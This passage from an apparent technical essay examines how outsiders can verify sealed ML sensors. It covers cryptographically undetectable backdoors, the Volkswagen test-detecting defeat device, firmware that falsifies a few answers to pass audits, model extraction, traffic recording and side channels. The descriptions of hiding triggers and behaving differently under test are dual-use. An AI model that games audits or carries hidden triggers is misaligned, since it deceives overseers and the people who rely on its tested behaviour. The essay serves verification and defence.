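A tester who has the weights, the numbers that define the network, may notice the part that checks signatures but still cannot find the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues devised other constructions that hide a backdoor from this tester too. In these, the company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or of sparse PCA (finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables).

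These constructions covered only networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that one of them was also weak, because an outsider without the key could manipulate the model more effectively than the key holder. Their construction works in deep networks if the first layer is a fixed random matrix and the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell the altered model from an honestly trained one. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended provably undetectable backdoors to standard image classifiers that someone else has already trained.

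*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a defender can recover a backdoor that entered a model only through the labels of its training examples, if the defender has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. A training procedure can install such a backdoor only if it can learn it from examples, so the defender can run the same procedure to recover it. This could help a sensor maker that had unknowingly trained on someone else's tainted data. It is little help to a verifier who distrusts the maker, because the maker can write a backdoor directly into the weights or the firmware, and a verifier outside a sealed unit has neither the weights nor examples of the trigger.

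### Room for a backdoor in a ten-dollar module

The signature construction needs an input with more bits than the signature. The small pictures in the open-source person detector have 9,216 pixels, so a 2,048-bit signature stored at one bit per pixel would use less than a quarter of them. An attacker can insert the signature this way if they can edit the picture file. A burglar in front of a camera cannot set the last bit of a single pixel, and the lens, lighting and electrical noise would scramble the signature.

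Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that a message survives damage, can make the backdoor less fragile, but the burglar would then need a larger pattern. Even without the redundant bits, a printed 2,048-bit signature needs a grid of about 46 by 46 squares. If the card filled the whole view, each square would be about two pixels wide in the small picture and about seven in the full picture, which is 320 pixels wide. A backdoor that checks a signature is therefore awkward to hide in a very small model but more practical in firmware that examines the picture before shrinking it.

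The hidden check can also be ordinary code in the firmware instead of part of a neural network. Many microcontrollers already verify a signature on their own software when they start, and the same kind of code could verify a signature in a picture. An expert who examined only the model file would find nothing wrong, because the check would be a few lines of code outside it. A compiler, the program that turns the model into instructions for the chip, can also insert a backdoor that the model file does not contain.

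If a tester sees only the pin, the maker can hide the backdoor with the 40-square card and doesn't need signatures. Signatures matter if somebody later extracts the firmware. If the firmware contained the pattern, whoever extracted it could copy the pattern. If it contained only a hash of the pattern (a short fingerprint that is hard to reverse), a computer trying a billion patterns a second would find the right one within about 18 minutes. If the firmware checked for a signature instead, that person would learn that the backdoor existed but couldn't use it.

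### The Volkswagen engine controller

The best-documented case of an embedded device that detected it was being tested is the engine controller in Volkswagen's diesel cars. Regulators measure exhaust in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turn on rollers while the driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The American FTP-75 schedule, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Any laboratory can repeat the test because the schedule is published, but manufacturers also know exactly what a test looks like.

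In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) analysed the controller's software to work out how it used this information. When the engine started, the software checked that the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and that the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals. If these conditions were met, as they are at almost any start, the software assumed that a test was under way and ran the engine cleanly.

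The software compared the distance the car had covered with the time elapsed. It stored up to seven pairs of curves, each giving the shortest and longest distances a car could have covered by each moment of a particular test. Once the distance fell outside every pair, the software ruled out a test and switched to its road settings. These could, for example, feed less exhaust back into the engine. Feeding exhaust back lowers emissions of nitrogen oxides but produces soot that wears out the filter. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

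The software could mistake an ordinary drive for a test with little consequence, so it mainly had to avoid missing a real test, which could have exposed the company. Some versions from December 2014 also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver has no need to turn when the car is tested on rollers. California's regulator was investigating Volkswagen by then.

The exposure began when engineers from West Virginia University fitted diesel cars with portable exhaust analysers and drove them in ordinary traffic, on a contract from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. In results published in 2014, two Volkswagens far exceeded the limits they met in the laboratory. Regulators pressed the company for an explanation, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused it of cheating. Volkswagen then admitted the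 software was in 11 million vehicles, as Scientific American reported.

The road measurement was a black-box test, since the engineers measured only the exhaust. It detected the high emissions because the software treated the drives as ordinary ones, but it could not establish why the emissions were high. The British, German and French governments later tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to the University of Michigan. Those manufacturers argued that legal exemptions covered their cars. A method summarised on the ICCT's *VW defeat devices* page is also external but goes further, using seven steps of systematic vehicle tests to look for a suspicious change in the emission controls.

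Contag and colleagues instead wrote a program that searches the controller's firmware for pairs of curves. They ran it on 926 versions, some from Volkswagen's repair portal and others from car-tuning enthusiasts. It flagged 406 as possibly containing a defeat device, the legal term for this kind of mechanism. The earliest version they had with the test curves dated from May 2007, more than eight years before the formal accusation.

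The Fiat 500X had a simpler device, a timer that made one kind of exhaust cleaning less frequent once the engine had run for 1,600 seconds, about the length of a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test. The search program looked only for curves, so it could not find this timer.

Bosch supplied the controller, and Contag and colleagues found no evidence that car makers had written any of its code. Car makers adjusted it by setting constants, such as the points on the curves. The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch had created both defeat devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat had then enabled them. Warden and colleagues' ban on updates to ML sensors has one exception, which lets an integrator load new model parameters. The diesel cars weaken the case for that exception, because setting constants was enough to turn on code already in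 the controller.

### What a person detector could recognise

A person detector could use many signs to recognise a test. Volunteers stand still at fixed distances for repeated readings, or a monitor shows one labelled picture after another, which rarely happens in a home. Even Euro NCAP's partly random test of driver monitoring has a fixed rhythm that a car could recognise.

Once the firmware recognises a test, it may need to falsify very few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the minimum for a fairness test. Let d be the true gap between two groups, ε the largest gap the rules allow, and n_min the number of people in the smaller group. The number of answers to change is at least

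(d − ε) × n_min

Suppose a detector catches 96% of light-skinned people and 90% of dark-skinned people, the rules allow a gap of five percentage points, and the tester tries 200 people from each group. The gap is one point over the limit, so changing 0.01 × 200 = 2 of the 400 answers is enough for the detector to pass.

Godinot and colleagues propose making the provider answer a much larger set of questions before it can learn which answers the auditor will use. A cryptographic technique then lets the auditor retrieve those answers without revealing which ones they are. To be sure of passing, the provider has to falsify many more answers, which raises the risk of changing one that the auditor already knows. The tester of a sealed unit can easily keep the choice of scenes secret, but needs to know how the unit would have responded to them outside a test. If the firmware treats everything in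 the laboratory as a test, the tester has to observe the unit somewhere else.

For a person detector, the equivalent of a road test is a trial in people's homes. A trial would catch a unit that works worse for almost everyone outside the laboratory, as Volkswagen's cars did, but not one that ignores a single burglar with a particular card, because that unit would work properly whenever the burglar was absent.

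### Whether a small model is easier to audit

A model that fits on a microcontroller can implement fewer behaviours than a large one, so misbehaviour ought to be easier to detect by testing. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) examined this idea for fairness audits in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* In their setting, the auditor knows the type of model and sees its answers to a limited set of questions. The company may then replace the model with any other of that type that gives the same answers. An audit is robust if no such replacement can change the fairness gap much.

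If the type is so flexible that it can produce any pattern of answers, the greatest possible change in the gap is

2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

Testing a tenth of each group leaves a possible change of 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. The formula depends on how many people the auditor tests but not on which ones, so no way of choosing them can do better than random sampling.

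Simpler models left less room for manipulation. Godinot and colleagues tested models on a tenth of the people in each of three tabular datasets. Linear models and perceptrons, another very simple type, allowed hardly any manipulation in the two larger datasets, which covered 6,172 and 22,268 people. Even these models allowed enough manipulation to be hard to audit in the smallest dataset, which covered 395 students.

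A vision model that is tiny by a phone's standards can still be flexible in this sense. One with 250,000 weights, at one byte each, would fit in half the working memory of an ESP32-S3, whereas a linear model needs only about one weight per table column. The experiments did not include image models, so it is unknown where a person detector falls between these extremes.

A more serious obstacle is that the verifier of a sealed unit doesn't know what type of model it contains. Godinot and colleagues point out that an auditor without this knowledge is in the same position as one facing a model that can produce any pattern of answers. Even if the maker truthfully names a small, simple model, the firmware around it could contain other rules. The chip's memory limits how many exceptions those rules can list, but a single timer or 40-bit trigger takes up only a few bytes.

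### Reconstructing the model from its answers

A tester who could recover the model from its answers could study the copy on a fast computer. Cryptographers have made progress on this even in the hard-label setting, where the network gives only its final answer, such as "dog" or "car", without a confidence score. Their method relies on the structure of ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise.

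The boundary between "person" and "no person" in such a network is made of flat pieces that meet at creases. The attacker takes one input on each side of the boundary and repeatedly halves the distance between them to locate a point on the boundary very precisely. The attacker then follows the boundary to a crease, where a neuron switches on or off. The change in slope there reveals information about that neuron's weights.

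*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack that took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. A network with few neurons can have that many parameters, because each neuron in the first layer has one for every input value. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) says the earlier attack was demonstrated only on networks with at most four neurons in their hidden layers, and that its running time grew exponentially. It presents the first method in which both the number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially, which usually means that larger networks remain manageable.

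Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found an exception in which a single neuron that is almost always active can stop the attack. The attacker must see the neuron switch on or off to recover its weights, and that switch becomes exponentially harder to observe as the network gets deeper. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) includes black-box experiments on a version of LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) is a still newer attempt.

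Even a successful reconstruction could miss a backdoor. If the signature check were part of the network, some of its neurons would never switch on for any input the tester could produce, so they would leave no crease in the output to find. If the backdoor were in ordinary code outside the model, the reconstruction would recover the model without it.

### One bit at a time

These attacks also depend on sending the network exact numbers, but the tester of a sealed person detector can only arrange a scene in front of the lens. Fifty halvings locate a boundary to about one part in 10¹⁵, but a pixel stored in eight bits has only 256 levels, so halving its brightness range ends after eight steps. The firmware then blends neighbouring pixels when it shrinks the picture, and the model's weights are rounded to eight bits, which breaks up the straight lines that the attacks rely on.

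Noise is worst close to the boundary, where the tester needs precision for the attack. There, the same scene sometimes raises the pin and sometimes doesn't. To tell a scene that raises it 51% of the time from one that raises it 50% of the time, the tester needs about 10,000 readings, which take 24 minutes at seven a second. The attack needs many such points, and the lighting must stay the same throughout.

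A confidence score would make testing much easier, because the tester could see the score change long before the answer did. Both the open-source detector and the Person Sensor report one. The ideal person detector in the 2022 proposal has only its output pin. At seven readings a second, the pin gives the tester at most seven bits a second, compared with about 2,200 from the Person Sensor.

The narrow interface that Warden and colleagues recommend leaves the tester fewer combinations of settings to try, but the tester also learns less from each trial. The limited output that keeps pictures inside the unit also hides evidence about the model. Measuring the chip's power use could recover some of that evidence, but that goes beyond testing inputs and outputs.

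The maker could add a test port that accepts exact pictures and returns full confidence scores. But this would widen the interface that the design is meant to keep narrow, and the firmware could reliably detect a test by checking whether the port was connected.

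## Recording the traffic of devices on sale and taking them apart

A verifier who has learned all they can from a device's output pin can still examine the device in ways its maker never offered. Outsiders have recorded what products on sale send over the network, copied software out of them, recovered deleted files from their memory and measured the radio waves their chips give off. Most of this work concerns data claims, which staged scenes reveal very little about.

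### What encryption leaves visible

The verifier records a product's traffic by connecting it to the internet through a computer that copies every packet in both directions. A sealed sensing unit without a network connection has no traffic of its own, so the verifier records the traffic of the lamp or speaker that contains it. Encryption hides the contents of the packets but not the addresses used to deliver them, so the verifier can see where they go. The product usually has to look up each address by name first, and the name often reveals the company or the purpose. The recording also includes the time and size of each packet.

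For a data claim, size is often the most useful of these, because it puts an upper limit on what could have left. Speech compressed to 16 kilobits a second takes up

16,000 × 3,600 ÷ 8 = 7,200,000 bytes an hour

or 7.2 megabytes. If a smart speaker sends half a megabyte during an hour of conversation, it has not sent a recording of the whole hour at that quality.

This limit is much less reassuring if the speaker contains a model that turns speech into text. People speak about 150 words a minute, and an English word with its space takes up about six bytes, so a full transcript comes to

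150 × 60 × 6 = 54,000 bytes an hour

or 54 kilobytes, less than a hundredth of the size of the recording. That is small enough to hide in telemetry, the routine status reports that most connected products send. A person detector needs even less. One bit a minute, for whether somebody is in the bedroom, adds up to about 66 kilobytes in a year. On-device inference lets a product keep its raw data inside, but it also shrinks the most revealing part of those data until an outsider may not notice them leaving.

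The verifier can check whether a smart speaker sends more traffic during an hour of speech than during an hour of silence. A maker who expected this test could have the speaker store the transcript and send it overnight, or pad every status report to the same length, so the test is better at catching careless leaks than deliberate ones.

### Televisions that identify what is on the screen

Samsung, LG and the other major makers of smart televisions build in automatic content recognition, or ACR. The television repeatedly captures the picture on its screen, computes a short fingerprint from it and sends the fingerprint to a server, which looks for a match in a library of programmes and advertisements. The company can then sell advertising based on what the household watches. Like an ML sensor, the television is supposed to send only a compact result.

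Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024), in *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, recorded the traffic of Samsung and LG televisions in Britain and the United States without decrypting it. A script switched each television on through a smart plug, used it in one way for an hour and switched it off again. The team started recording before the television had power, because devices make most of their name lookups in the first few seconds. They covered six uses of the television, with the owner logged in or out and with tracking allowed or refused.

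Neither company publishes a list of its ACR servers, so the researchers counted traffic to every domain with "acr" in its name. These are the British totals in kilobytes for one hour, with the owner logged in and tracking allowed:

| Use of the television | LG | Samsung |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home page only | 265 | 186 |
| Broadcast channel through an antenna | 4,760 | 750 |
| Maker's own free streaming channels | 263 | 154 |
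| Netflix or YouTube app | 264 | 190 |
| Laptop or games console on an HDMI cable | 4,297 | 387 |
| Picture mirrored from a phone or laptop | 266 | 52 |

Traffic from the LG set rose almost as much as it did for broadcast television even when the set was used purely as a monitor for a laptop connected by HDMI. In the United States, traffic was also high on the makers' own streaming channels. Logging out made no material difference. Refusing tracking stopped all traffic to the ACR domains in both countries.

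Anselmi and colleagues saw data leaving the televisions, but they inferred from its volume that it was fingerprints. The LG set sent a batch every 15 seconds, or 240 an hour. It sent more data in the broadcast hour than in the idle hour, and the difference averages about 19 kilobytes per batch. LG's documentation mentions a capture every 10 milliseconds, which would make 1,500 captures per batch and leave about 12 bytes for each. A recognisable picture does not fit in 12 bytes, so the television did not send every picture it captured. But 19 kilobytes is enough for one small compressed screenshot per batch, and the recordings cannot rule that out. Decrypting the traffic would settle the question, and the team planned to attempt it next.

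The study is good evidence that opting out stops the ordinary ACR service, but it does not establish that no viewing data leave the television by another route. The researchers selected the domains by name, so they would have missed fingerprints sent to a server called something else. They also defended their choice of domains partly on the grounds that traffic to them stopped after opting out, which makes the result somewhat circular.

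A transcript could also go unnoticed in the variation of the televisions' idle traffic. Two idle hours in Britain on the LG television, one logged in and one logged out, differed by 6.7 kilobytes. A family that talks for three hours a day would produce 162 kilobytes of transcript, or 6.75 kilobytes an hour if the television sent it evenly over the whole day. Nothing suggests that LG does this, but an hour-long recording might not reveal it.

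The study covers two brands, apparently with one television of each in each country, and gives no firmware version. The paper is inconsistent about traffic volumes. In its text, Samsung's televisions send up to twice as much data as LG's, but in its tables, which count traffic in both directions, LG's exchange several times as much as Samsung's. The researchers published their code and data, so anyone with a similar television can repeat the test after an update.

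In December 2025, Texas sued Samsung, LG, Sony, Hisense and TCL over ACR under its law against deceptive trade practices, according to The Record's *Texas sues 5 smart TV manufacturers over data collection practices*. The state alleged that the software can capture the screen every 500 milliseconds, TechSpot's *Texas sues five smart TV makers* reported. A Samsung guide for advertisers, cited by Anselmi and colleagues, gives the same interval, so the state could have learned it without examining a television. The complaint against Sony, quoted in MediaPost's *Texas Sues Smart TV Companies Over Privacy*, accuses the company of monitoring what people watch "across streaming apps". The 2024 recordings had suggested that ACR did not monitor viewing on Netflix and YouTube, but the researchers had not tested a Sony television.

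A court soon ordered Hisense to turn off ACR for Texans, according to *Texas Files Suit Against Smart TV Makers Over Spying Features*, a post on the personal blog Lon.TV. Samsung settled in February 2026, agreeing to stop collecting ACR data without informed consent and to add clear consent screens, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Samsung Updates Privacy Notice to End Paxton TV Spying Lawsuit* (2026). A customer who refuses consent still has to record the television's traffic to check whether it is collecting ACR data anyway.

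### A model taken from the iPhone

A verifier who could read a device's software would have less need to read its packets. Outsiders sometimes find the firmware in an update file, copy it from the storage of a device they control, or read it from the memory chip. They can then test the model directly and look for code that the maker did not mention.

Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would compare photographs to be uploaded to iCloud with a list of known images of child sexual abuse. A neural network called NeuralHash would turn each photograph into a short code, or hash, meant to stay the same if the picture was slightly changed. Later that month, a developer called AsuharietYgvar found a version of the network already in iOS 14.3, an earlier release of the iPhone's operating system, and rebuilt it in Python. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from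 iOS 14.3* reports that the code was among hidden interfaces, under the name MobileNetV3.

Within hours, another user had produced a collision, two different images with the same hash (Tsai, 2021, *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision*). *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier, 2021) reported early tests in which the hash tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation. A day later, *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions* (Dwyer, 2021) described collisions in a public photograph collection between pictures that nobody had altered to make them collide.

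An iPhone owner could hardly have found any of this by testing the phone, because it does not display the hash. Outsiders who had the model file found it in about a day. Their findings also apply to every iPhone with the same build of iOS 14.3, provided Apple gave them all the same software.

Apple replied that the extracted version of NeuralHash was not the one it would use, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Nobody outside the company could test that claim, because the final version was not on any phone they could buy. A commenter in Hacker News' *Convert Apple NeuralHash model for CSAM Detection to ONNX* (2021) also pointed out that hashes from the extracted copy could differ by a few bits from those made on a phone, because small rounding differences between processors build up over more than 200 layers.

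The model was also only part of the system. A match depended on Apple's list of hashes, and Dwyer observed that outsiders could not inspect the images behind the list, so they could not tell whether a government had secretly added pictures of something else. Apple also planned to run a second model on its servers, so a collision on the phone would not necessarily have led to a false report. The company abandoned the system in December 2022.

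### Police cameras bought second-hand

Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that read number plates and microphones that detect gunshots, mainly to police forces. The security researcher Jon Gaines took some of its devices apart. Ban the Cams' *AI Surveillance* (2025), an article on a campaign site, credits Gaines and the acoustic scientist Benn Jordan with finding outdated operating systems, weak access controls and ways for an intruder to run code remotely, all on second-hand hardware.

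Gaines compiled the results in a white paper on 5 November 2025. It contained 51 findings, according to a count on the personal blog SimeonOnSecurity (2026). In its reply, Flock Safety said the research covered its audio detectors, plate readers, a separate computing unit and several Android apps.

The public register of software vulnerabilities describes some of the findings more precisely. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47824* (2025), an entry republished by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, states that plate readers with firmware up to version 2.2 store their code without encryption, and rates the problem 2 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59409* (2025) states that Falcon and Sparrow plate readers with build OPM1.171019.026 went on sale with the developers' Wi-Fi credentials readable in the firmware, and rates this problem 7.5. In Google's numbering scheme for Android, the middle part of that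 build number stands for 19 October 2017.

The register counts unencrypted code, the low-rated finding, as a flaw because an intruder could read it, but a verifier who doesn't trust Flock also needs to read it. If the company encrypts the code on its next cameras, it will fix the flaw but also keep independent auditors from reading the code.

Flock disputed how much the findings mattered. In its *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025), Flock Safety wrote that a camera keeps footage only very briefly after sending it to the cloud, that the cloud platform was unaffected, and that it saw no need at that time "to remediate devices currently deployed". It promised over-the-air updates and better factory settings from the second quarter of 2025. Have I Been Flocked's *Has Flock Been Hacked*, an article by critics of the company, quotes the white paper as stating that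 Flock had not confirmed whether it had fixed or planned to fix any of the problems. A teardown could test the claim about short storage by copying the memory of a camera that has been in use for some time.

In December 2025, Jordan discovered, without opening a device, that livestreams from some of Flock's AI-powered cameras were open to anyone on the internet. Reporters for 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* watched a camera zoom in on a man rollerblading along a path in Georgia and follow him. The picture was sharp enough to show that he was watching rollerblading videos on his phone. These were not the plate readers that Gaines had dismantled, and examining the plate readers' firmware would not have revealed the exposure.

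The register entries apply to particular firmware versions, and a passer-by cannot tell which version a camera runs. SimeonOnSecurity puts the number of Flock cameras in the United States at more than 80,000. The findings also concern what an intruder could do. Weak access controls may let a camera leak data, but they do not show that Flock collects more than it admits.

### Locks and copyright law

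Software in a phone or an Android-based camera is easier to read than software in a small sensing unit. Many microcontrollers, including the ESP32-S3, let the sensor maker encrypt the memory that holds the firmware and disable the connection that programmers use to read it. An outsider who copies the memory chip then gets only encrypted data. Researchers have broken some protections of this kind by inducing faults in the chip, but this takes skill and may destroy several units.

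American copyright law also limits this work. It forbids circumventing a technical lock on software, with an exemption for good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, so how a researcher obtained the hardware can become part of the dispute. In *Trust Me, Bro*, van Pelt quotes Flock as writing that an individual had brought it security findings after acquiring a device "through illegal, unauthorized means". Van Pelt takes this to refer to Gaines. Ban the Cams describes the hardware only as second-hand.

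The exemption covers the search for security flaws. It less clearly covers breaking a lock to prove that a sensor maker deliberately has its devices send pictures back to the company, because the firmware may then be working as designed.

### Deleted files in a crashed Tesla

A television or speaker that sends nothing may still be storing data. The clearest case of an outsider recovering such data, contrary to the maker's account, is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash.

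On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, which blamed the driver.

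After a crash, a Tesla's computer compresses what the cameras and sensors recorded into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. In a lawsuit over one crash, the plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced video from the forward camera and some log data, and told the court it had nothing more. It maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot from the car, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

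The Florida Highway Patrol had the car's computers. Two months after the crash, an officer took them to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data and told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Thadani and Siddiqui reported these events in the Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*.

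The plaintiffs obtained the computers in August 2024 and hired a specialist, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years copying data from Autopilot computers. Tesla proposed switching the computer on to see what it held, but the specialist objected strongly. Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where it is stored, and its contents remain until other data overwrites them. Starting the Autopilot computer can trigger software updates and other automatic processes that overwrite those contents. The specialist instead worked on a forensic copy, which reproduces the memory without altering the original.

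Within minutes, greentheonly found the data, which the car had marked for deletion after uploading it. The copy also contained a confirmation, sent by Tesla's servers moments after the crash, that they had received the snapshot. Tesla then acknowledged having had the data from the start. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety.

The specialist used the recovered data to make a video of what the car had detected. The car had registered a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, while planning a path straight through the parked vehicle. At 62 miles an hour, those distances correspond to 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla's lawyer argued from the video that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued from it that the car had failed to warn that the road was ending.

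In an April 2025 order, Judge Beth Bloom called the failure negligent but was not persuaded that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose. She refused to decide the case against Tesla on that ground, but made the company reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of recovering the data. Tesla had argued that it had no reason to try the specialist's "unconventional and untested methods". The company's motive hardly matters to a verifier, because a company that searches the wrong index in good faith gives the same false answer as one that lies. In this case, only an independent copy of the memory exposed the false answer.

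In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) puts the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages for them to share. Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. So did a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

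The recovery proves what one car stored and sent on one evening. It also shows that a device said to delete each picture after use may only remove it from the list of files, leaving the picture in memory. Copying the memory would also settle whether an unplugged Person Sensor has lost its face data.

Such a copy may be harder to get in future. The specialist told the Washington Post that Tesla had tightened access so much that "I won't be able to extract the data" from a similar crash today. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, says that a memory card behind a Tesla's dashboard can hold data going back to the day of purchase, and that the format is proprietary and extraction very painful but possible. The plaintiffs also had advantages that a buyer of a ten-dollar module lacks. The police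 had kept the computers for five years, a court was supervising the exchange of evidence, and the sums at stake justified hiring experts.

### Measuring a chip while it runs the model

A chip gives off faint electromagnetic waves while it works, even if its memory is encrypted. The waves change with the operations the chip performs, so they form a side channel, an unintended source of information about the program. A verifier can record them even if the unit's official output is a single pin.

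In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) used this effect to work out the structure of neural networks on Google's Edge TPU, a chip that speeds up such networks in small devices. Google does not publish the chip's internal design. The researchers held a sensitive probe over a Coral Dev Board, a small computer that contains the chip, and recorded its emissions while it ran a network.

Each layer of a network has a type, a size and several other settings. The researchers counted 5,530 possible configurations for one layer. Two layers allow about 31 million combinations, and the number becomes unmanageable after a few more. The researchers therefore worked through the network one layer at a time. They recorded the emissions of the possible configurations for the first layer, chose the closest match to the unknown network, and then did the same for the next layer.

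The method averaged 99.91% accuracy on 18 well-known networks for recognising images, objects and body positions, and 14 of the results were perfect. The mistakes were small. In one network, for example, it found 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. Each layer took about three hours of computation, so the smallest network, with 28 layers, would need about three and a half days and the largest, with 242, about a month.

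This accuracy depends on favourable conditions. The researchers had physical access to the board, removed its cooling fan, knew which software framework it used and could load their own networks onto it for comparison. A verifier could not load networks onto a sealed unit that accepts no updates, but might be able to buy a development board with the same chip. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers. The emissions do not directly reveal both sources, and the researchers assumed in their evaluation that the attacker would guess them correctly.

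Kurian and colleagues recovered the structure of each network but none of its weights. Even so, a verifier who measured the layers would learn the type of model, which the auditors in Godinot and colleagues' study needed to know. The verifier could estimate how large and flexible the model is and check whether an update had changed its design.

The verifier still could not rule out a backdoor, because a tampered network can have the same layers as an untampered one and differ only in its weights. Measuring the accelerator would also miss a hidden check that runs on the main processor.

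Weights can be recovered from the emissions of some simpler chips. Kurian and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes a 2019 attack that extracted weights from a microcontroller but failed on a 32-bit one. The later Person Sensor uses a 32-bit chip, the ESP32-S3.

Chip designers regard these measurements as theft of a trade secret and are working to prevent them. Kurian and colleagues reported their method to Google and suggested defences such as inserting dummy operations at random moments to obscure the pattern of each layer. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) covers how to add side-channel protection to Edge TPUs that lack it. A verifier checking a model records the same emissions as a competitor copying it, so a defence that works against the competitor also works against the verifier.

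## Audits and certificates that need the maker's help

A sensor maker that wants an audit can give the auditor the firmware's source code, which makes most of the antennas and memory copiers unnecessary. But reading the code reveals what a unit on a customer's wall does only if the auditor can also check the steps between the code and the unit. The maker compiles the code into a program, converts the trained model into a smaller form and combines the two, and a factory loads the result onto thousands of chips.

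### Source code and training records

To check a data claim, a reviewer follows each picture through the program from the camera driver onward, listing every function that can read the picture and looking for any that stores it permanently, sends it over a connection or answers undocumented commands. For a small program that detects people, the reading is manageable. The reviewer can still overlook something, and some parts may come without source code. Espressif, for example, supplies the Wi-Fi software for its chips as compiled libraries.

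A claim about how the device behaves depends on its model, which is a long list of numbers. None of them corresponds to an instruction such as "ignore anyone who holds up this card", so a reviewer learns almost nothing from reading 250,000 weights. Mathematical analysis can fail too. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that their undetectable backdoor could also serve as proof of who trained a model. The trainer reveals a secret vector, and anyone can check it by giving the model two inputs. That vector is also the key to the backdoor, and nobody else can feasibly produce a valid one, including an auditor who has the full description of the model and every weight in it.

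The auditor could instead ask for the training data, code and settings, train the model again and compare the results. Under ordinary conditions, the results will differ. In *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, Yadav (2026) trained one small image classifier five times with the same data and the same random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices. The five models classified between 272 and 276 of 300 test pictures correctly, and between 263 and 268 after conversion to eight-bit numbers. The variation came from the graphics processor, which does not calculate in exactly the same way every time. When Yadav turned on a setting that forces it to, all five models scored 273 before conversion and 269 after, but training took about 2.3 times as long. Equal scores do not prove that the weights were equal, but an auditor could compare the weights directly.

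Repeatable training would still not rule out the backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues, in which the company tampers only with the random numbers. To rule those out, the auditor would have to choose the random numbers, and the maker would have to sell the model trained with them.

### Building the same program twice

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools and instructions gets the same program, bit for bit. Ordinary builds are often not reproducible for trivial reasons. The compiler may write the date or a folder name into the program, or process the files in a different order. Developers who want reproducible builds remove these differences and publish the version of every tool. The auditor then compiles the reviewed source code and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the maker's program.

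If the hashes match, the maker did not add source code to the program after the review. A match does not rule out a backdoor inserted by the compiler, because the compiler would insert the same one in both builds.

The model passes through extra steps of its own, including compression, graph conversion, hardware-specific compilation and integration with the firmware (*Edge AI and TinyML for Resource-Constrained Agriculture*, 2026). *Energy-Aware Multi-Exit TinyML for Smart Zero-Energy Devices* (2026) describes a process that stores the converted model in the firmware as a read-only array. An auditor who has the converted file can easily check this last step by searching the firmware for the same bytes. Recreating that file from the trained model may be harder, since Yadav lists non-reproducible conversion among the problems of getting a model to work on a board.

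### Backdoors that appear at eight bits

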